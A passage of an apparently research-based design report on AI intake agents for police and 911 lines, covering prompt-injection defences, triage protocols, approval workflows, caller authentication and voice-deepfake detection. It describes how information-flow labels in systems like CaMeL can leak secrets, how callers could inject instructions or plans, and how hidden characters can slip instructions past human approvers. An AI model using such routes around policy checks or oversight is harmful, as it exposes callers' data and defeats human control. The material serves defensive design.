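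Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways that secrets can leak despite those labels. In the first, a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the secret account balance is low. When the balance is high, the removal step never runs, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret, and the program can use it to reveal the high balance. The second leak is through the code that retries a program after the policy has blocked it. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one small fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

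CaMeL's protection also makes the agent less useful. Garby and colleagues found that switching on its policy checks halved its usefulness on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. Their own agent, with its checks on, did about as well as CaMeL without them. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, and a computer has checked the proofs behind its labels. How much usefulness an agent loses to strict checking therefore seems to depend heavily on its design, though one set of banking tasks is weak evidence of how either system would cope with a police force's work.

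Labels also have to last as long as the data. *SPA* (2026) extends the approach to agents that keep data from one request to the next. Its planner commits to a complete program before any tool runs, and stored results keep their restrictions in later requests. Incident records also need to keep their restrictions when later requests use them.

All these designs protect control flow, meaning which actions a system takes and in what order, but they can't correct a false report. If a caller makes up a burglary, for example, CaMeL will still send the false address to the correct officer.

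They also assume that whoever writes the request is trustworthy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a fixed plan does not stop injections in the user's own prompt. If a planning model took requests directly from callers, an attacker could help write the program. The operator can avoid this by writing the plan in advance for each type of call, so that callers supply only the answers.

### Making the model follow a written protocol

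Nurses who give advice by telephone already work from plans of this kind. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system in which a language model follows the nurses' written guidelines instead of judging urgency itself. The model uses the note a nurse writes during a call to choose the most suitable of 314 guidelines. Each contains yes-or-no questions, ordered from those that call for an ambulance to those that allow care at home. The model answers every question from the note, and software then bases the recommendation on the first "yes", starting at the most urgent level.

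The researchers tested the system on 566 invented cases with 14 possible recommendations, and used the same model, GPT-5.2, for every method.

| Method | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges freely | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| Model reads the chosen guideline, then judges | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Model answers the questions and software decides | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline. The fixed rule added five percentage points, and it lets a reviewer see which question decided the case. On 50 of the cases, the system was right 98% of the time, compared with 94.4% for a panel of five expert nurses. The system was also more consistent than the model judging freely. When the researchers ran a simpler version of the test ten times on those cases, the system was right every time on 47, while the model judging freely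 was right every time on 28 and wrong every time on 12.

These results overstate accuracy because the guidelines' publisher wrote the cases, each to test a particular question in a guideline. On two sets of cases from elsewhere, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those cases lacked enough detail to reach a recommendation without asking the patient more questions, and real callers also leave out important details.

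The system also treats anything missing from the note as false. That would be dangerous in an intake agent, because a caller who has not mentioned a weapon may not have had a chance to. An intake agent therefore needs an "unknown" answer from the start. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version with this answer, which leads to another question or to a nurse.

None of this tested a protocol against liars. A protocol leaves less room for persuasion, since a claim to be a police chief changes nothing unless the protocol includes a question about it. But a single false "yes" at the top level decides the outcome, and a caller who knows the protocol knows which question to lie about. It therefore makes sense to use the protocol to decide how soon a person takes the call, and the thresholds for evidence to decide what form the response takes.

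### A narrow tool on the New Orleans emergency line

The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs 911 in New Orleans, uses AI for one kind of call, reports of car crashes. Its director, Karl Fasold, said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each crash brings about 20 or more calls. Most of those callers have nothing to add, but each takes up a call-taker's time.

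OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) describes a tool that answers only when every call-taker is busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported and known to responders. The tool tells callers that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns them to the queue for a person. After a "yes", the tool says that the centre knows about the crash, asks callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and tells the others that they may hang up. The centre keeps the recording and the usual call data.

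*How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, by the tool's vendor, Carbyne, reports more than 3,500 events in 90 days and a drop of over 30% in redundant calls among the calls the tool handled.

This design prevents most of the attacks described so far. The tool needs only one word from the caller, and any other word sends the caller to a person, so an injected instruction has nothing to control. As described, the tool doesn't send police, look up a record or change an incident. A swatter who reaches it ends up back in the queue, where he would have been without it.

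People calling about other emergencies may still lose time. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers more than 12 hectares, which in a city can include hundreds of homes. Someone there whose husband has collapsed must listen to a question about a car crash, say "no" and wait again for a call-taker. Callers who say "no" should at least keep their original place in the queue.

A mistaken "yes" is more serious. After a second crash on the same street, a driver may think the question is about his own accident, say "yes" and hang up, believing help is coming. A commenter quoted by TechSpot wondered what would happen to someone who pretends to order a pizza because an attacker is listening. That caller would reach a person because the answer isn't "yes", but a frightened caller who agrees with whatever the voice asks might not. OPCD says its compliance team has audited the tool heavily, but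 gives no figure for callers who said "yes" and had a different emergency, which it could work out from the recordings.

An attacker could also exploit the trigger by filing a false crash report, which would show everyone nearby the extra question whenever the call-takers were busy. The operator could reduce this risk by switching the tool on only after a responder at the scene has confirmed the crash, and switching it off when the road is clear.

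The tool most likely began running in late 2023, though accounts conflict. OPCD's explanation gives autumn 2023, and OPCD's *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First to Implement Carbyne's New* (2023) announced in June that the launch would come in the last quarter of that year. But Fasold, in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, wrote in August 2026 of "the past two years". Shreveport Times' *New Orleans using AI to answer 911 calls instead of human dispatchers* (2026) originally said that the agency was "currently testing" the tool, while the corrected version, Shreveport Times' *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), also gives two years. "Two years" is probably a loose description of nearly three.

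The newspaper's first headline had said that AI would answer 911 calls "instead of a human". Worried residents called council members and the mayor's office, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). OPCD complained that the reporter had never contacted it, and the newspaper apologised, according to OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026). The dispute was about the newspaper's reporting, but it also raises the question of what the agency tells its callers. OPCD had announced the tool publicly three years earlier, yet the greeting it describes does not tell callers that the voice is an AI, which would take only one more sentence.

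Fasold is much less cautious about 311, the city's non-emergency line. He told Axios that an AI mistake there is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". That is true of most 311 calls, but some emergencies reach such lines anyway, so an agent there needs the same default of handing the call to a person.

### Which actions need a rule or a person

Most intake agents do several things, unlike the New Orleans tool, which does only one. The permissions below let an agent act freely where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

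| Action | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a general question | Agent | It uses approved articles only |
| Bring in a person | Agent | No rule may block the transfer |
| Record a new report | Agent | The record marks it as one caller's unconfirmed account |
| Add to an existing report | Rule | The new entry leaves earlier entries unchanged |
| Move a call up the queue | Rule | Only listed answers count, and a person takes the call next |
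| Give the status of a case | Rule | The caller has passed an identity check, and the tool returns only a fixed status |
| Treat a call as a duplicate | Rule | A responder has confirmed the incident, and the caller can stay on the line |
| Lower a priority, or close or withdraw a report | Person | The person contacts the complainant through details already on file |
| Send responders or a public alert | Person | The request separates confirmed facts from claims |
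| Disclose names, addresses or other records | Person | The person checks who is asking and why |
| Approve a payment | Person | Some evidence comes from a source other than the claimant |

The table treats raising and lowering urgency differently. A lie that moves a call up the queue makes other callers wait longer, but a call-taker soon hears the story and can question it. If a lie closes a report, a person may never look at it again. The agent can therefore decide on its own to involve a person, but not to exclude one.

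Rules should run in ordinary software where possible, because adaptive attackers have broken many defences that rely on a model's judgement. Ying and colleagues built a checking model, AgentVisor, that reduced attack success to 0.65% and lowered the agent's usefulness by an average of only 1.45%, but they tested it only against hand-written attacks. A second model is a reasonable extra check on actions that the rules already allow.

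The rule that only a person can send responders must not delay help when a caller reports violence. As soon as a caller reports a threat to life, the agent should connect them to a call-taker and keep filling in the form while the call-taker listens.

### Where human approval fails

The bottom rows of the table depend on people having the time and information to refuse. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that people who find requests annoying stop reading them. Few supervisors would stay alert if they received 200 requests a shift and only one in 2,000 was hostile. They would see a hostile request about once in ten shifts, and they would be right 99.95% of the time if they approved everything without reading it.

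Operators should therefore ask for approval rarely, and only for actions that matter. The type of action should trigger the request, because a system that relies on suspicious wording will miss attacks that sound normal. One of the SentryBench defences missed a false claim of authority this way.

It is harder to prevent approvers from deferring to the machine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research in which experts often ignored useful advice from algorithms, while lay people often relied on it too much. An agent's recommendation may also bias how the approver reads the evidence, much as officers in Michigan tended to confirm the priority that a call-taker had given. For serious actions, the screen could show the caller's words first and reveal the recommendation only after the approver has made a choice. This takes longer, so it is better suited to closing a report than to responding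 to a shooting in progress.

Even a careful approver can be misled by a bad summary, and the agent writing the summary may be the one the caller has just deceived. Text can also contain characters that a model can read but people cannot see, so an approver may unknowingly pass on an instruction. Dong and colleagues add that many interfaces show only the agent's final reply or a general description of the action, and hide the details the tool will receive. Someone who approves "send the caller an update" may not notice that the update contains another person's address.

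Ordinary software should therefore build the approval screen from the tool call and the stored transcript, after removing invisible characters. An approver who has to decide whether to send armed police needs to see:

- the exact action, including the address, the number of officers and the message they will receive;
- the caller's own words, with times, a link to the recording and any earlier version of the story;
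- which facts come from a source other than the caller, and which questions remain unanswered;
- other possible responses, such as sending officers with a warning that nobody has confirmed the report.

The last item matters because people who can only "approve" or "reject" tend to approve anything that might be a real emergency. Even with a perfect approval screen, an approver can confirm only that the proposed action fits the report. People handled every stage of the Wichita call and still sent armed officers to Andrew Finch's home, because nobody had evidence from outside the call.

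The operator must also decide what happens if nobody responds to a proposal. A proposal to close a report should expire and leave the report open. A proposal to send responders should pass within seconds to another call-taker, then to a supervisor or a neighbouring centre, until someone makes a decision.

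## Checking the caller's number and location

Before the caller speaks, the telephone network supplies a number and, on emergency lines, usually a location. Swatters often fake the number and rarely call from where they claim to be, so an agent should check both. But plenty of honest people call from a hidden number or from a phone that is far from the emergency. The agent can use the results to decide what to ask and what to tell responders, but not to decide whether someone gets help.

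### What a 911 centre receives

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone companies in the United States. Its 911 reliability rules cover, among other services, two data feeds called automatic number identification and automatic location information (FCC, 2026). Their contents depend on the kind of phone.

| Information | Who supplies it | How accurate it is | What can go wrong |
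|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed number | The caller's telephone company | Exact, if genuine | The caller can spoof it, and an office may show only its main number |
| Registered address of a landline | The telephone company, from its customer records | Usually the right building | The record may be out of date |
| Registered address of a VoIP line | The customer | Only as good as what the customer entered | The customer may have moved or lied |
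| Position of a mobile phone | The mobile carrier, using its network and the handset | Within 50 metres for most calls | Early in a call, the centre may see only the nearest mast |
| Height of a mobile phone | The mobile carrier | Within 3 metres for 80% of calls from capable phones | Few centres can convert it into a floor |

The FCC (2015) set the 50-metre standard. Its rules required mobile carriers to supply either an address or a position accurate to within 50 metres for 70% of 911 calls within five years, with a further deadline after six. A circle of that radius covers about 0.8 hectares, which may hold several houses or a whole apartment block. This is accurate enough to distinguish a caller in Wichita from one in Los Angeles, but not a resident from a neighbour who makes a false report to have him arrested.

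Height data help less than they should, according to the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025). Carriers report height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, not above the street. Even a perfect conversion could be one floor out, since a 3-metre error is about the height of a storey. Call-takers want a street address with an apartment or room number. The FCC (2020) has required carriers to send one since January 2022 whenever they technically can, but in 2025 very few mobile calls came with one. The carriers planned a national database of indoor beacons and Wi-Fi hotspots to supply these addresses, but abandoned it.

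### What reaches a non-emergency line

A police non-emergency line usually has an ordinary telephone number, and the network treats calls to it much like any other call. The agent gets a displayed number and perhaps the result of an authentication check, but no automatic location. A city also can't assume that it may reuse emergency data on its service lines, because the FCC restricts vertical location data from 911 calls to 911 purposes unless the caller consents or the law requires another use.

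The agent therefore has the least information on the lines where VoIP hoaxes tend to arrive. The FBI warns that VoIP numbers used in swatting often appear as all zeros, all nines, blocked or unavailable. It also advises people to weigh such signs together, which matters here because a woman hiding from a violent partner may block her number too.

An agent can also ask the caller for a location, or text a link that lets a smartphone share its position. Software can fake a shared position, so a position from the carrier deserves more trust. If someone's life may be in danger, a call-taker can ask the carrier to locate the phone. The area code is almost useless for locating a caller, since people keep their mobile numbers when they move.

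The agent should transfer the call rather than tell the caller to hang up and dial 911, because a real victim may not get a second chance to call. Redialling would help check the caller's location, since a call from a mobile phone in the house would produce a location, while a swatter in another state would reach the wrong centre or none at all.

### How telephone companies sign a call

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards that lets a telephone company vouch for the number a call displays. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the process, which in a typical call has five steps:

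1. The caller's company considers what it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use the number.
2. It creates a small digital record with the number, its own name and an attestation level of A, B or C, and signs the record with a secret key. To do this it needs a certificate from an approved authority.
3. It attaches the record to the message that sets up the call, together with the location of a matching public key.
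4. Other companies along the route pass the record on.
5. The recipient's company uses the public key to check the signature. It can then use the result when it decides whether to label or block the call.

| Level | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer and has verified that the customer may use this number |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
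| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B |

These levels concern only the caller's right to use a number, not whether the report is true. A swatter who opens a VoIP account can legitimately use the number that comes with it. Even if he gave the company a false name, his calls may arrive with an A and a signature that looks normal.

### Where the chain breaks

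A call keeps its signature only if every network on its route is internet-based, because older equipment cannot carry the signed record. Companies often choose the cheapest route for a call, so an honest caller can lose a signature by chance. Trade groups have told the FCC that scammers choose routes with older equipment on purpose. In 2025 the FCC proposed giving older networks two years to convert or adopt another way of authenticating calls, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*.

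Calls from abroad normally enter through a US gateway company, which does not know the caller and gives them a C. But a call from abroad can also carry a domestic signature. The STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the system, decided in 2025 that foreign companies may sign calls from US numbers themselves. Banking groups told the FCC that illegal callers typically set up a US telephone company to start each call, then connect someone overseas once the victim answers.

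Resale creates another gap in caller verification. A VoIP company may rent capacity from a larger company, which signs the calls but knows only the reseller. There may be several resellers between the company that signs a call and the person making it.

Some companies also sign calls wrongly. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that carried an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice. The FCC also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B. In 2025 the STI-GA withdrew the right to sign from 99 companies for unpaid fees, another 99 for missing financial data and seven that had lost their FCC registration. Its annual report mentions no company that lost the right because it signed calls wrongly.

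The record can also be lost on the operator's side. If a city forwards its line to the company that runs the agent, the call may arrive without the original details. T-Mobile has told the FCC that this loss already causes carriers to block and mislabel calls. A buyer should place test calls from several carriers and check which details reach the agent.

### How much an attestation level is worth

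Adoption has risen, but unevenly. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed that month, the highest share the company has recorded. In earlier TransNexus figures cited by the FCC, the share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. TransNexus sells authentication software and counts calls received by its customers, so the national figure may differ. TNS (2025), another vendor, found that among the largest US carriers, 84% of calls were signed in the first half of 2025, but that rates were far lower where smaller carriers were involved.

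In the August data, 33.8% of calls arrived with an A. (The three levels add up to 47.5%, not 54.8%, and TransNexus does not explain the difference.) An agent that distrusted every call without an A would distrust about two calls in three. If callers in Phoenix resembled this sample, the agent would distrust about 400,000 of the city's 605,000 non-emergency calls a year, nearly all from people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

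TransNexus also counts robocalls, which are automated calls that usually play a recording. They made up 3.2% of all calls, 1.6% of those with an A and 7.8% of those with a C. So a C multiplies the odds that a call is a robocall by about 2.6, and an A halves them. These changes are small, and a swatter who speaks to the agent isn't making a robocall. Nobody has published the same figures for hoaxes, so a builder who needs a starting likelihood ratio for hoaxes should choose one close to 1.

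The name of the signing company may be more useful than the letter. Ten companies with especially high robocall rates gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed in August. If several hoaxes come through one small company in a week, the next report of a shooting through that company deserves extra checks. The signature also lets investigators trace a call faster, even when it didn't prevent the hoax.

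### What the rules require in 2026

With some exemptions, US voice companies must sign calls on their internet-based networks. A company that hires another to do the signing must still choose the attestation level itself and have the calls signed with its own certificate. Companies must also take effective measures to know their customers, and may accept calls only from companies listed in a federal database. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports more than 11,000 filings in that database, while the STI-GA counts just over 1,900 companies that can sign. Resellers account for part of the gap because they must file but need not sign.

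In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on requiring companies to verify new customers' identities, which would address accounts opened under false names. In May the FCC proposed stricter conditions for each attestation level and a base fine of $1,000 for each wrongly signed call. The company that deals with the caller would have to choose the level, even if it is a reseller. Companies would also have to block unsigned internet calls, except calls to 911, the 988 suicide line and other public safety services. The rules would take effect at least a year after the FCC published a final version.

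*Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from obtaining US numbers directly. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* adds that VoIP companies, including those with existing access to numbers, will need new national security certifications. These rules restrict which companies can hand out numbers, but they will not stop a swatter from opening an account with an approved company.

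The authorities responsible for nearly 1,700 centres have asked to receive 911 calls in an internet format, and the FCC expects its May proposals to help reduce spoofing once the whole system uses that format. A company may not block a 911 call unless it knows beyond doubt that the call is unlawful. This exception names 911 but does not mention a police force's ordinary number, so call-blocking software could stop an honest caller before the agent answers. The FCC has asked whether to add other emergency services. Until it adds them, an operator should ask its carrier to switch off blocking on the agent's line.

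### What a return call can show

Calling back is a good test for a spoofed number because the return call goes to the number's real owner. In the 2006 hoax in Alvarado, Texas, the dispatcher's screen showed the number of the man the caller was impersonating. A second dispatcher who called that number might have found him safe at home and could have warned him that police were outside.

Calling back does not expose a false report when the caller controls the number, as Barriss did in Wichita. A hoaxer can use a disposable VoIP number for a single hoax, answer the return call and repeat the story.

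Suppose 60% of real callers and 50% of hoaxers with disposable numbers answer a return call. An answer then multiplies the odds of a real emergency by 1.2, and no answer multiplies them by 0.8. Neither result should change the response. Real callers may not answer because they are hiding, are hurt or have a flat battery.

If a stranger answers and knows nothing about the call, that is much stronger evidence of a hoax. If this happens in 1% of real emergencies and 20% of hoaxes, the odds that the report is true fall to a twentieth of what they were. A report with a 20% chance of being true would drop to about 1.2%. Under the assumptions used earlier, that is still just high enough to send officers with a warning. An attacker inside the house might also answer the phone and say everything is fine.

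When someone reports violence, the agent should never hang up to call them back. It can keep the first call open and call the displayed number on a second line. If the number is genuine, the second call will usually reach voicemail, a busy signal or the same caller. If someone else answers, the first caller may have spoofed the number or borrowed the phone, and the agent may be able to find out which by asking the person who answers one question.

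Return calls work best for requests that can wait. If someone asks to withdraw a report or asks about a case, staff can ring the number the complainant gave when making the report. If a stalker has spoofed that number, the return call will reach the complainant instead. The displayed number alone should never be enough to give a caller access to a record. Even a return call may reach an abuser who shares the complainant's home or phone, so staff should also ask for something only the complainant is likely to know, such as a code word agreed when the report was made.

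### A rule for the agent

The phone's location is useful only when compared with what the caller claims. If the phone is in Ohio, its location conflicts with a caller's claim to be inside a house in Kansas, but not with a caller's claim to be in Ohio and worried about her father in Kansas. The agent should therefore ask "Where are you now?" separately from "Where is the emergency?" and store both answers.

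Ordinary software, not the language model, should then compare the phone's position with the two addresses. The software needs the uncertainty estimate that carriers must send with a mobile 911 position. If the phone appears 180 metres from the house, the caller may well be inside if the uncertainty is 200 metres, but is probably down the street if it is 30 metres. A VoIP customer's registered address should count as the caller's own statement, because the customer supplied it.

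| What the software finds | What the agent does | What responders learn |
|---|---|---|
| The phone is at or near the scene | It trusts the claimed location more and continues | The carrier places the phone near the address |
| The caller claims to be at the scene, but the phone is elsewhere | It asks again where the caller is, and the software alerts a call-taker and starts other checks | The caller claims to be inside, but the phone is elsewhere |
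| The caller claims to be elsewhere, and the phone agrees | It asks how the caller knows and who is at the scene | The report comes from someone who is not there |
| No location is available | It continues as usual | Nobody has confirmed where the caller is |

In every row, the agent immediately transfers a caller who reports a threat to life to a call-taker. If the number is missing, the call is unsigned or a return call goes unanswered, the agent may ask another question or add a note to the record, but it may not end the call, lower its priority or delay the transfer. Contact Center Pipeline similarly advises centres to send help even when they doubt a call, and to tell responders about the doubts. It also describes software that compares a caller's stated location with the available data.

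Even a match supports only the claim that the caller is there, not the claim that someone has a gun, so it should not by itself turn a cautious visit into an armed entry. A person who lies about a neighbour or a former partner may be calling from next door.

An agent following this rule would probably have found no location for a line like the one in Wichita, and it would not have exposed Barriss. But the dispatcher would have received a record that the caller claimed to be in the house and that nothing supported the claim, and could have told the officers outside.

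### Honest callers who fail the checks

Relay services let people who are deaf or have difficulty speaking make calls through an interpreter or in text. Convo, a video relay provider, told the FCC that its carrier planned to give all its users' calls a C. Another provider, Hamilton Relay, said carriers rate its calls inconsistently. The FCC has asked whether relay calls should get an A automatically, and whether criminals could exploit that. An agent that ignores the letter when setting priority avoids the problem. It should also recognise the announcement that opens many relay calls, accept that the voice belongs to an interpreter, and ask for the user's location in case the location data are for the relay centre. Any return call should go through the same service.

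A test that only checks whether the caller's phone is near the emergency will wrongly flag people calling about a relative who is far away, friends who see a suicide threat online, and alarm companies with customers in several states. The agent can avoid most of these errors by asking where the caller is and checking that the answer matches the phone's position. Someone calling about a relative may know very little about the scene, so the agent should also ask for the relative's number and the name of anyone nearby.

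A phone without a service plan can still dial 911, but it has no working number for a return call. The FCC has asked whether its own proposals might lead companies to block such calls. These phones normally can't reach non-emergency numbers, so this mainly affects agents on emergency lines, like the one in Seoul. Agents on other lines will get calls from people in a similar position, who have borrowed a phone or are using a calling app over Wi-Fi. Calls from visitors with foreign phones may also arrive with a C attestation or no signature.

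For victims of domestic violence, these checks can be dangerous. A victim may hide her number, refuse to share her location or use a phone her partner doesn't know about. He could hear that phone ring when the agent calls back, or see a text with a location link on its screen. Early in the call, the agent should ask a yes-or-no question about whether it is safe to call or text her, and treat silence as "no". If the call drops before she answers, a call-taker should decide whether to ring back. The software should also keep her location out of automatic messages and case-status replies, because her partner may be the next person to ask about the report.

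## Judging whether a voice or picture is synthetic

An agent that suspects a caller's voice is synthetic should ask more questions, and should never withhold help for that reason. Torswats apparently used a synthesized voice for nearly all of his recorded hoaxes, and software can now recognise many such voices, at least in clean recordings. But detectors also flag real people, some honest callers speak through a machine, and a swatter can use his own voice.

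### How software copies a voice

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes three ways to make an artificial voice. Text-to-speech software breaks written words into individual speech sounds, predicts how each should sound, and uses a program called a vocoder to produce the sound wave. Voice cloning adds to this a numerical description of one person's voice, which the software extracts from a recording that may last only a few seconds. Voice conversion takes one person's speech, separates the words and pitch from the sound of that person's voice, and rebuilds them in another person's voice.

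Voice conversion suits a live call because the attacker can just talk. With text-to-speech, a person or another program has to write every reply first, though Torswats seems to have done that quickly enough. Criminals also use live imitation in business fraud. *RTCFake* (2026), a collection of 600 hours of speech sent through real communication platforms, cites a $499,000 fraud in 2025 that involved an AI imitation of a chief executive in a Zoom meeting.

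A swatter can hide his own voice behind any invented one, so he doesn't need to copy a real person's. Cloning matters when an attacker wants to impersonate a particular person, such as the complainant in a case or a supposedly kidnapped relative. Recordings to copy are easy to find. Scammers take them from public social media accounts, websites and voicemail greetings, according to police in Lawrence, Kansas, cited by Axios.

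### How well people recognise a copy

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners thought a voice clone and the original were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) is the largest listening study, with 1,768 people making 35,532 judgements in an online game about real voices and fakes from 138 speech systems. About half the clips were real, and players could replay each one before deciding. Players spotted 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to spot, at 61.3%. Players recognised only 64.1% of the real voices, down from 72.7% in 2021. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious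 of real speech. Part of the fall may instead be because the real clips in 2026 included recordings found online, which can sound worse than studio speech.

A call-taker's suspicion that a voice is fake is weak evidence. Players called 71.2% of the fakes and 35.9% of the real voices fake, so a listener's verdict of "fake" only about doubles the odds that a voice is synthetic. A call-taker may do worse, because she hears the caller once, while typing. Players improved slightly with practice, from 67% right in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, but the game told them the answer after every clip, and a call-taker may never learn whether she was right.

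Accuracy varies widely in other experiments. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, many of which put accuracy between 60% and 80%, and some far lower. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged clips of telephone scams and were right only 37.5% of the time, though the sample is too small to establish that people do worse than chance. The listeners relied on emotion and manner of speaking, which software increasingly imitates. Müller and Choong also cite research in which assumptions about accents and background noise misled listeners. A call-taker who judges by ear may therefore doubt some groups of honest callers more than others.

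### What a detector's error rate means

An automatic detector scores each recording, and the operator chooses the score at which it raises a flag. A stricter setting catches more fakes but also flags more real voices. The false-alarm rate is the share of real voices the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of fakes it lets through. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the two are equal. At that setting, a detector with an equal error rate of 5% flags 5% of real voices and misses 5% of fakes.

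The equal error rate makes detectors easy to compare, but researchers find the setting that produces it after the test, when they know which recordings were fake. An operator has to choose a setting in advance. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a detector on real and fake speech collected online, using the setting that had given it an equal error rate of 0.21% on its usual test recordings. The equal error rate on the online speech was 11.2%, but at the earlier setting the detector rejected 78.7% of the real voices.

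Adjusting the setting to new recordings is risky when nobody knows which of them are fake. Zhou and Wang tried a method that treats the most suspicious quarter of recordings as fake and the least suspicious quarter as real, then looks for a boundary between them. It cut false alarms on the online speech to 47.3%, but it let every fake through on another collection, in which 96% of the recordings were fake. On a police line, by contrast, almost all callers are honest. Even the most suspicious quarter would consist almost entirely of honest people, so this method would probably flag many of them.

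### From test recordings to telephone calls

The best-known tests of synthetic-voice detectors come from ASVspoof, a series of public research challenges. In the fifth challenge, held in 2024, the organisers' own baseline detectors had equal error rates above 29% (*ASVspoof 5*, 2024). Detectors have improved since then. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report a rate of 0.14% for their company's detector on the same challenge's 680,774 test recordings.

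Detectors do much worse on recordings from real use. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven research detectors on real and fake speech of 180 public figures, collected from seven social media platforms. Seven of the detectors had equal error rates below 2% on an older ASVspoof test, but all eleven had rates between 40% and 50% on the social media recordings, where 50% is chance. Selvarajan and colleagues later ran their detector, ARCAS, on the same recordings.

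| Recordings | Detector | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5, all conditions | ARCAS | 0.14% |
| ASVspoof 5, narrow-band telephone compression | ARCAS | 0.10% to 0.29% |
| Speech played through a loudspeaker and recorded again | ARCAS | 16.29% |
| Social media, 14 languages | ARCAS | 11.05% |
| Social media, 14 languages | Eleven research detectors | 40% to 50% |

False-alarm rates can also vary by language. In a test with eight languages, ARCAS flagged 22.3% of real Polish speech as synthetic, but no more than 4.4% in any other language. A city whose residents speak many languages needs to know the rate for each one.

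Telephone lines filter out most sound above about 4 kHz. This filtering, like compression, can erase traces of synthesis or add distortions that resemble them. The second row of the table suggests that a detector can learn to handle these effects, but unfamiliar compression still causes errors. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026), a simple detector's equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the compression did not match its training data. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports more errors with stronger compression. Two of the methods tested mainly made real speech harder to recognise as real, and on an intake line those errors would affect honest callers.

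*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) found that noise and short recordings also make detection harder. *SENTRY* (2026), a design for screening live calls, requires a verdict in the first seconds, when the detector has the least audio to analyze. An intake agent can avoid this problem if a flag never determines whether someone gets help, because the detector can then keep analyzing the call and revising its score.

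Detectors' error rates also vary by speech generator. The detector in *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) had an overall equal error rate of 8.52% on ASVspoof 5, but more than 20% on two of the generators. An attacker can raise a detector's error rate, according to *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026).

Nobody appears to have published a test of these detectors on emergency calls, so the closest evidence comes from emotional speech. In *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, Chen and Koppisetti (2026) set the thresholds of seven detectors on speech with a steady emotion, then tested them on speech in which the emotion changed. In one collection of conversations, the false-alarm rate on real speech rose by up to 24.4 percentage points. Two of the detectors reacted strongly when real speakers became more agitated, as a caller might when someone starts breaking down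 the door. Most of the seven were already worse than guessing on those conversations, and all were trained on an ASVspoof collection released in 2019, so the figure doesn't predict how a current product would perform. It is still a good reason to distrust any false-alarm rate that a vendor measured on calm speech.

Illness may cause similar errors. *HCFD* (2026) found that detectors trained on standard collections of fakes did not work well on recordings of people with various clinical conditions. Such an error could delay an ambulance for a caller whose speech is slurred by a stroke.

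### Two hoaxes in 10,000 calls

Suppose a phone line receives 10,000 calls, and two are hoaxes in a synthetic voice. A detector catches both and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,998 calls. About 200 of its 202 flags are false, so a flagged call has only about a 1% chance of being a hoax. A flag is fairly strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a hoax by 50, but those odds started at 1 to 4,999.

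Published error rates give similar results. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* reports a false-alarm rate of 1.5% and a miss rate of 5% for one commercial detector. The table applies these rates, and two results for ARCAS, to the same 10,000 calls.

| Source of the error rates | Hoaxes caught, on average | False flags | Share of flags that are hoaxes |
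|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| Aurigin AI, public ranking | 1.9 | 150 | 1.3% |
| ARCAS, ASVspoof 5 | 2 | 16 | 11% |
| ARCAS, social media | 1.6 | 426 | 0.4% |

Even in the best row, eight out of nine flags are false. With a 2% false-alarm rate, a line as busy as Phoenix's would produce about 12,000 false flags a year, or 33 a day, and staff would soon stop checking them.

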